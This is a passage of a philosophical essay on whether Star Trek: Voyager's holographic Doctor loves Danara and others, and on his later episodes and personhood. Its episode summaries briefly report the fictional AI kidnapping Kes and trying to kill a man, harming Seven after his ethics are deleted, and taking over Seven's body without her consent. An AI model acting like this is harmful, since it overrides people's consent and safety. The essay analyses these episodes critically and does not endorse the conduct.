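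Kyla Ebels-Duggan raises a more serious worry, that a lover on this account might work out what is good for his beloved and override her own view of it. The Doctor lacks Danara's experience of living in her diseased body, but he argues with her instead of simply treating the poisoning, and she makes the decision.

This account does not require felt emotion. Harry Frankfurt, one of its main defenders, writes that love is "neither affective nor cognitive. It is volitional". He means that love depends less on what a person feels than on stable motives that guide what the person does. If the Doctor's motives are stable, a functional emotion would be enough for love on Frankfurt's view.

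Other philosophers think that love is a way of valuing a particular person. David Velleman thinks that people have a worth that makes them irreplaceable, and that love is a response to this worth that lowers our emotional defences against someone. The Doctor usually hides behind his accomplishments, but he tells Danara that he was hardly anyone before she came, which is about as undefended as he gets. It is less clear whether Velleman's account requires felt emotion. A sceptic and a believer could both describe the Doctor's change of manner in these terms, although it is natural to think that only a being with feelings has emotional defences to lower. Felt emotion seems even less necessary in Irving Singer's version, in which the lover gives the beloved a special value by committing himself to her and treating her ends as important.

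If love is an emotion, the Doctor's plea can't settle whether he loves Danara. The encyclopedia describes emotions as combining an evaluation, a motive and a characteristic feel. The plea shows that he thinks Danara is worth saving and that he is trying to save her, but no speech could show that he feels love. Kind concludes that if love is an emotion, there is something it is like to love, so a machine would have to be conscious to do it.

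Some emotion theorists, such as Annette Baier, look for a history in which two people's emotions become tied together. The Doctor's plea has a little of this, since he models it on Danara's confession about her life before she met him. But they have known each other for only a few days, and if the emotions have to be felt, even a longer history would leave doubt about whether the Doctor feels them.

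### A job description for a lover

In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots* (2017), Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank asked whether a real robot could take part in mutual love with a human. They wrote a "job description" for such a robot based on three common ideas about love: that lovers are a good match, value each other as irreplaceable individuals, and commit themselves to each other. They tentatively concluded that such a robot is possible in principle but hard to achieve, and they didn't expect one soon.

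The Doctor is a strong candidate for the first two parts of the job. He and Danara share a profession and a dry sense of humour, and nobody designed either of them to suit the other. He is curt with nearly everyone else aboard, so she can be fairly sure he isn't this warm with all his patients.

Commitment is more difficult. Nyholm explains in an article from the University of Michigan's Rackham Graduate School that a robot programmed to follow someone around wouldn't be committed to that person, because commitment is a kind of choice. We value a partner's staying partly because the partner could leave. The Doctor has a stronger claim to commitment than a robot built to love its buyer, since nobody programmed him to love Danara and he resisted the idea at first. But he can't leave the ship, and she will be gone within weeks, so he never gets the chance to stay with her or to walk away.

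A defender of machine love could reply that humans don't choose love freely either. Biology and upbringing push them towards it, they speak of falling in love, and partners in arranged marriages often come to love each other. That is a fair answer to anyone who doubts the Doctor's love because he was programmed, but it doesn't show that he would be free to stop loving.

The defender could also say that we never see anyone's inner commitment, only what they do over the years, and that it would be unfair to ask more of a machine. This is sensible advice on how to treat the Doctor, but we still wouldn't know what he feels.

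### Persons made by relationships

In *The Programmable Other* (June 2026), the Jungian counsellor Peggy Vermeesch argues that the structure of artificial persons' relationships matters more than the usual question about them. She concludes that personhood is "an emergent relational process that develops over time" rather than a fixed category. She credits Kes, the first crew member to consistently treat the Doctor's thoughts and emotions as genuine, with helping him become an independent individual.

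Vermeesch builds her case on other episodes and doesn't discuss Danara. Her main example is "Fair Haven", from January 2000, in which Captain Janeway takes a liking to Michael Sullivan, a holographic Irish publican. Janeway makes him better educated and more outspoken, adjusts his height and deletes his wife. She leaves him when she catches herself about to reprogram his snoring. Sullivan gets drunk, starts a fight and climbs a tree, shouting her name. The Doctor advises Janeway to stop controlling the relationship and let Sullivan snore, and she has the computer lock her out of the code that governs his behaviour. For Vermeesch, giving up control makes a real relationship possible, although Sullivan still doesn't know that he is a hologram.

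By that standard, the Doctor and Danara do well. Both know he is a hologram, neither rewrites the other, and each changes through knowing the other. Vermeesch also cites the psychologist Anat Perry, who argued in 2023 that people can't feel uniquely valued by an AI system that would respond with similar enthusiasm to anyone else. This objection doesn't apply to the Doctor, who has never been equally enthusiastic about everyone.

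Vermeesch's argument is more helpful on personhood than on felt emotion. A relationship can give people duties towards a hologram and change how he behaves without revealing whether he feels anything. She calls Sullivan's suffering "actual or perceived". The difference may not matter much for Janeway's side of the affair, but it matters a great deal to Sullivan if he is suffering.

Making personhood depend on recognition also creates a problem. An identical EMH on a ship with nobody like Kes aboard could run just as long and complain just as bitterly, but on a strict reading of Vermeesch he would be less of a person because his crew ignored him. Kes instead argued to Janeway in 1995 that the crew should treat the Doctor better because of what he already was.

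## The Doctor's later life, from 1996 to Starfleet Academy in 2026

According to Memory Alpha, the Doctor and Danara have two weeks together before she rejoins her people. They meet again in "Resolutions", which aired on 13 May 1996. Janeway and her first officer, Chakotay, have caught a virus that the Doctor can't cure after a month of trying, and the crew asks Danara for help. She has an antidote, but the Vidiians travelling with her ambush Voyager. During the fighting she secretly contacts the Doctor, whom she still calls Shmullus, and arranges to send the antidote across. They have no time to talk about themselves. DeCandido marked "Lifesigns" down over the parting, which he blames in Reactor on the series' habit of finishing each story within the hour. He finds it amusing that Taylor and Biller complained about the running subplots in "Lifesigns", because he thinks the romance needed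 to be one.

### Lost memories and a way out of sickbay

In "The Swarm" (25 September 1996), the Doctor begins to forget things, first the words of a duet and then how to perform surgery. He has run for two years on a program meant for two months, and has filled it with opera and friendships. Torres could restart him, but he would lose everything he has learned. He is willing, but Kes insists that he is a person and the crew should try to heal him. A diagnostic hologram of Zimmerman is astonished to find relationships with women among the additions to his program, and asks whether they found him attractive. Danara is presumably one of these women. After the repair, the Doctor behaves as if he has just been switched on for the first time, until he starts to sing his part of the duet. DeCandido, in Reactor, thinks this amounts to a death, with a duplicate taking over, and is annoyed that later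 episodes almost entirely ignore it. The m0vie blog (2016) also objects to how the series undid the loss.

Two months later, in "Future's End, Part II", the Doctor acquires a mobile emitter, a 29th-century device a few centimetres long that can project him anywhere. If he had had it in February, he could at least have considered leaving with Danara. According to the m0vie blog, the device changed the character into someone who wants to be more than he is without wanting to be human. That seems broadly right, although near the end of the series he tells Janeway that he would once have given anything to be flesh and blood.

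In "Real Life", from April 1997, the Doctor programs a holodeck family with an adoring wife and two obedient children, Jeffrey and Belle. Torres can't stand them and, with his permission, makes them more realistic. Jeffrey takes up with rough friends, and Belle suffers a fatal injury playing a dangerous sport. The Doctor switches the program off so that he won't have to watch her die. A year earlier he had urged Danara to choose a long and painful life over a few painless days, but now Paris has to persuade him to face pain himself. He returns to the program and mourns Belle with his wife and son.

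In "Message in a Bottle", from January 1998, the Doctor travels to a distant Starfleet ship and meets a newer model of EMH. He boasts that he has had sexual relations. The other hologram protests that they aren't equipped for that, and the Doctor replies that he made an addition to his program. He doesn't name his partner, but it was most likely Danara, in the parked car on Mars. If so, he has recovered at least some of his memories of her.

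### "Latent Image"

The Doctor's attachments do him the most harm in "Latent Image", which aired on 20 January 1999. While scanning the crew, he finds a scar on Harry Kim, the young operations officer, from an operation that used the Doctor's own technique but that he can't remember performing. He asks Seven of Nine for help. She is a human who was absorbed as a child by the Borg, a collective of cyborgs, and she joined the crew around the time Kes left. She finds that his memories of an ensign named Ahni Jetal have been blocked, and nobody admits to knowing Jetal. The Doctor suspects that somebody will tamper with him again, so he has the computer copy his recent memories and sets his camera to photograph any intruder, who turns out to be Janeway.

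Eighteen months earlier, an alien had shot Kim and Jetal. The two had equal chances of survival, and the Doctor had time to save only one. He chose Kim, and Jetal died while he operated. Afterwards he couldn't stop going over the decision, until he was raving and throwing fruit in the mess hall. Janeway had the crew block his memories of the incident and of Jetal herself. Now she intends to do it again. The Doctor asks how she would like it if he operated on her without her consent, and she answers that she could live with it if it saved her life. Janeway tells Seven that he is "more like that replicator than he is like us", referring to the machine that makes her coffee. Seven, who is part machine, asks whether Janeway would treat her the same way.

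Janeway reconsiders and lets him see the memories. He breaks down again, appalled that he chose a friend. Torres is ready to rewrite his program, but Janeway now wonders whether they were wrong the first time. "We gave him a soul," she says, and asks whether they have the right to take it away. Instead the crew take turns sitting with him. Two weeks later he is still in distress when he notices that Janeway, exhausted from keeping him company, has a fever. He sends her to bed and reads from the book she leaves behind, Dante's *La Vita Nuova*, in which the poet dates his new life from his first meeting with the woman he loved. The Avocado's *You Talking Trek to Me?* observes that another person's illness finally gets him out of his own misery. According to DeCandido's *Latent Image* (2021), in the first draft he let her sleep and picked up the book. Most of the cast preferred that version,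 but the broadcast one shows him caring for somebody again.

Commenters on DeCandido's review disagree about whether the dilemma makes sense. One thinks an emergency program should pick at random between equal patients, and another thinks Kim's job made him the right choice anyway. The most persuasive reply is that the program must have rules for such cases, and that the Doctor panics because he thinks he has changed too much to apply them fairly. Friendship alone may have decided which of the two patients lived, yet "Lifesigns" does not address the risk to his judgment when he falls in love with a patient.

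The crew also has better evidence about his mind than it had in 1996. Janeway explains that his ethical and cognitive subroutines had formed a feedback loop, so he kept having the same thoughts. The crew could therefore trace his guilt in the program. That makes the guilt a functional emotion by any reasonable test, though it doesn't show that he felt guilty.

Janeway's remark about a soul is hard to reconcile with "Lifesigns" if she means that the crew gave the Doctor his feelings. He fell in love without anyone's permission, and Kes only told him what the feeling was called. Janeway's comment in the same conversation that they allowed him to evolve is closer to the truth. She doesn't say when he acquired his soul, so he could already have had it when he met Danara. The comparison to a replicator is harder to reconcile with the episode, because the Doctor needed advice about women.

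The Avocado finds that comparison jarring after Janeway has treated him as a colleague for more than five years, and suggests that she may be trying to convince herself. One of DeCandido's commenters thinks the writers made her prejudiced to get their story. Another replies that people can accept someone up to a point and still have biases that appear only under pressure. That explanation fits her record better, because she seems to accept his feelings as long as he can still work. She agreed to look for an alternative to restarting him in "The Swarm", and in "Retrospect", from 1998, she stopped him from deleting the additions to his personality after a death he felt responsible for. Between those two episodes, she had secretly blocked his memories of Jetal.

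Kes was aboard when Jetal died, and DeCandido can't believe that she would have kept quiet about the erasure. This is a serious hole in the plot, because Kes had told the Doctor that romance was not a malfunction and would surely have said the same about guilt.

In *Holo-Pursuits* (2017), a doctoral thesis at the University of Canterbury, Kim Parrent argues that Star Trek's holograms form a subordinate class that humanoids exploit and silence. She interprets "Latent Image" using the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that people under constant observation learn to police themselves. In her account, Janeway labels the Doctor a machine and he comes to judge himself by that label. He first claims the same right to consent as Janeway, but after watching his memories, he decides that he is defective and offers to help reprogram himself.

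One of Parrent's examples fits this sequence poorly. She quotes the Doctor telling Neelix not to waste his time on "photonic energy", but he says this during the original breakdown, eighteen months before he angrily claims his rights. He was already capable of both attitudes. Her argument about power is stronger. She notes that he never has full agency because others can always switch him off, and Janeway does so here despite the control she offered him in 1995. Janeway could also have removed Danara from his memory as thoroughly as she removed Jetal, and he wouldn't have known there was anyone to miss. According to the m0vie blog (2017), the episode presents memory as what holds a person's identity together, which makes the erasure worse than the loss of one bad day.

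### Seven of Nine

Three months later, in "Someone to Watch Over Me", the Doctor gives Seven dating lessons and bets Paris that she can bring a date to a reception without making a scene. They sing a duet, and he falls in love with her. She is hurt when she learns of the bet but forgives him, then tells him she needs no more lessons because nobody aboard would suit her. He doesn't tell her how he feels. He goes back to the holodeck and sings the title song alone.

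The Doctor has learned some tact since Danara, to whom he declared his feelings in the middle of brain surgery. His feelings for Seven are also better evidence of constancy, because he is still in love with her two years later even though she gives him no encouragement. Danara loved him back within days and was gone within weeks. His feelings for Seven are not entirely noble, though. In an episode from later in 1999, he daydreams about Seven, Torres and Janeway competing for him, and about painting Seven in the nude.

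### A conscience that others can delete

In "Equinox, Part II" (September 1999), the crew of another stranded ship holds the Doctor and Seven captive. They delete his ethical subroutines, which act as his conscience, and make him extract codes from her implants, a procedure that would leave her mentally disabled. He sings to her as he works. The other ship's captain stops the procedure.

In *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, Grech, Scerri and Zammit argue that people will need to build ethical subroutines into artificial intelligences, whether the machines have minds or only simulate them. They also discuss "Darkling", from February 1997, in which the Doctor tries to improve himself by borrowing traits from historical figures and accidentally creates a cruel second personality. This personality dismisses right and wrong as categories for the weak. According to Memory Alpha, he also kidnaps Kes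 and tries to kill the man she is fond of, claiming she is too innocent to manage without his protection.

Something like affection survives in both episodes, since he sings to Seven and wants Kes near him, but he no longer cares what either woman wants. If love means concern for another person's good, he stops loving them when he loses his conscience. Brain injuries can also make affectionate people cruel, so this doesn't show that his ordinary love is false. But an engineer can make the Doctor cruel in minutes and then reverse the change, which he finds disconcerting.

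Grech and colleagues are less convincing on "Latent Image", where they take the Doctor's choice to save Kim as a sign that an artificial mind could override its ethical programming, but his ethical subroutines were active enough to incapacitate him. They are more cautious about whether he has a mind at all, since viewers never learn for certain whether he and Data think or only mimic thinking.

### A son, a resignation and a borrowed body

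In "Blink of an Eye", from January 2000, the Doctor spends three years on a planet where time runs much faster than it does aboard ship. A few lines of dialogue establish that he lived there with a woman named Mareeza, whom he calls his roommate, and had a son, Jason, though he says only that it is a long story.

A week later, in "Virtuoso", he tries to resign and stay with aliens who adore his singing. He tells Janeway that she would let Kim go if Kim fell in love with an alien woman and wanted to live on her planet. Janeway eventually agrees, but the aliens then build a hologram with a wider vocal range and lose interest in him. He can now leave Voyager if he has a good enough reason, which he couldn't do when Danara left.

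In "Body and Soul", from November 2000, he hides inside Seven's implants and takes control of her body. He tastes food for the first time, eats far too much, and becomes aroused when another woman massages Seven's neck. Seven is understandably angry about how he treated her body. He enjoys having hormones, but he had already fallen in love twice without them, which answers the viewer who thought he needed them to be attracted to Danara.

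### What the hearing grants him

"Author, Author", which aired on 18 April 2001, late in the seventh and last season, gives the Doctor a legal hearing. He has written a holodeck novel about a hologram who suffers under a brutal crew. He wrote it partly because Starfleet has sent other holograms of his model to work in mines. His friends recognise themselves in the villains, and he agrees to revise it. The publisher, Ardon Broht, releases the first draft anyway, arguing that a hologram has no rights. Janeway challenges Broht before an arbitrator, using a new communications link to Earth that works for only a short time each day.

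The ruling is narrow. The Twelfth Guarantee, a provision of Federation law, defines an artist as a person who creates an original artistic work. The arbitrator extends that definition to the Doctor, which gives him an artist's right to control his work, and orders Broht to recall every copy. He declines to rule that the Doctor is sentient or a legal person, but encourages him to pursue the question when he gets home. The decision doesn't establish that the Doctor may marry, leave his post, or stop a captain from editing his memory. It also doesn't free the other holograms. Four months later, some are still working at a plant, where one recommends the novel to another.

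Data won more than this in "The Measure of a Man", because the court recognised his right to choose. DeCandido, in Reactor, is exasperated that nobody at the Doctor's hearing cites the case. The arbitrator's reasoning is also awkward, since he lets the Doctor use a definition that begins with "a person" while refusing to call him a person.

The witnesses describe how the Doctor taught Seven to be an individual, wanted to grow beyond his job, and disobeyed Janeway's orders. Reactor's list of the earlier episodes they draw on doesn't include "Lifesigns". His love for Danara would have been relevant, though Broht could have answered that a program was only doing what it was programmed to do.

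A month later, in "Renaissance Man", the Doctor believes he is dying and tells Seven that he loves her. He recovers and hides in sickbay for a week out of embarrassment. In the finale, "Endgame" (23 May 2001), he is crestfallen to find that she is seeing Chakotay. The same episode shows an alternative future in 2404, where he has a wife named Lana and has finally chosen a name, Joe, after her grandfather. Danara had also named him after a relative, her uncle. An older Janeway then changes history to bring the ship home sooner, which erases that future and his marriage.

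### Belle and SAM

*Starfleet Academy*, a series that began in 2026, is set some eight centuries after *Voyager*. The Doctor is still running and now works at the Academy, where a young holographic cadet called SAM wants him as her mentor. He keeps putting her off, and the episode "The Life of the Stars", which aired on 26 February 2026, explains why.

SAM's program is failing after a traumatic mission, and the Doctor and Ake, the head of the Academy, take her back to her makers' world. He refuses even to hold her hand during the examination. As Reactor's *Theatre Kids* (2026) recounts, he then tells the story of Belle. Since her death he has outlived everyone he was close to on Voyager. He avoids new attachments because he can't face losing anyone else, and he calls himself a coward.

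SAM's trouble is that her makers created her as a seventeen-year-old, so she never had the childhood in which people learn to cope with pain. The Doctor recommends that they restart her as a baby, and he raises her himself. Time passes quickly on her world, so only a few weeks pass at the Academy during those seventeen years. She keeps her old memories alongside the new ones. The diagnosis could also apply to the Doctor, who began life as an adult and needed the crew to sit with him for weeks after he learned what he had done to Jetal.

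DeCandido admires the episode for treating a loss as lasting, which older television seldom did. Some of his commenters doubt that this loss deserved such treatment. One argues that Belle was never sentient, and that the Doctor first responded to her injury by turning her off. This commenter compares his grief in 1997 to crying over a novel, but adds that Belle may since have come to represent greater losses in his memory. Another replies that he still formed a real attachment to her. Whether Belle had a mind matters more to what she suffered than to whether he loved her, since he could have been devoted to a daughter who felt nothing.

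Reactor's account of the episode mentions Belle and the son from "Blink of an Eye", but not Danara. Danara would have been an easier choice to defend, because nobody doubts that she had a mind. But Belle is a much closer match for SAM, because she was a holographic daughter who died, while Danara was still alive when she left the Doctor and went back to her patients.
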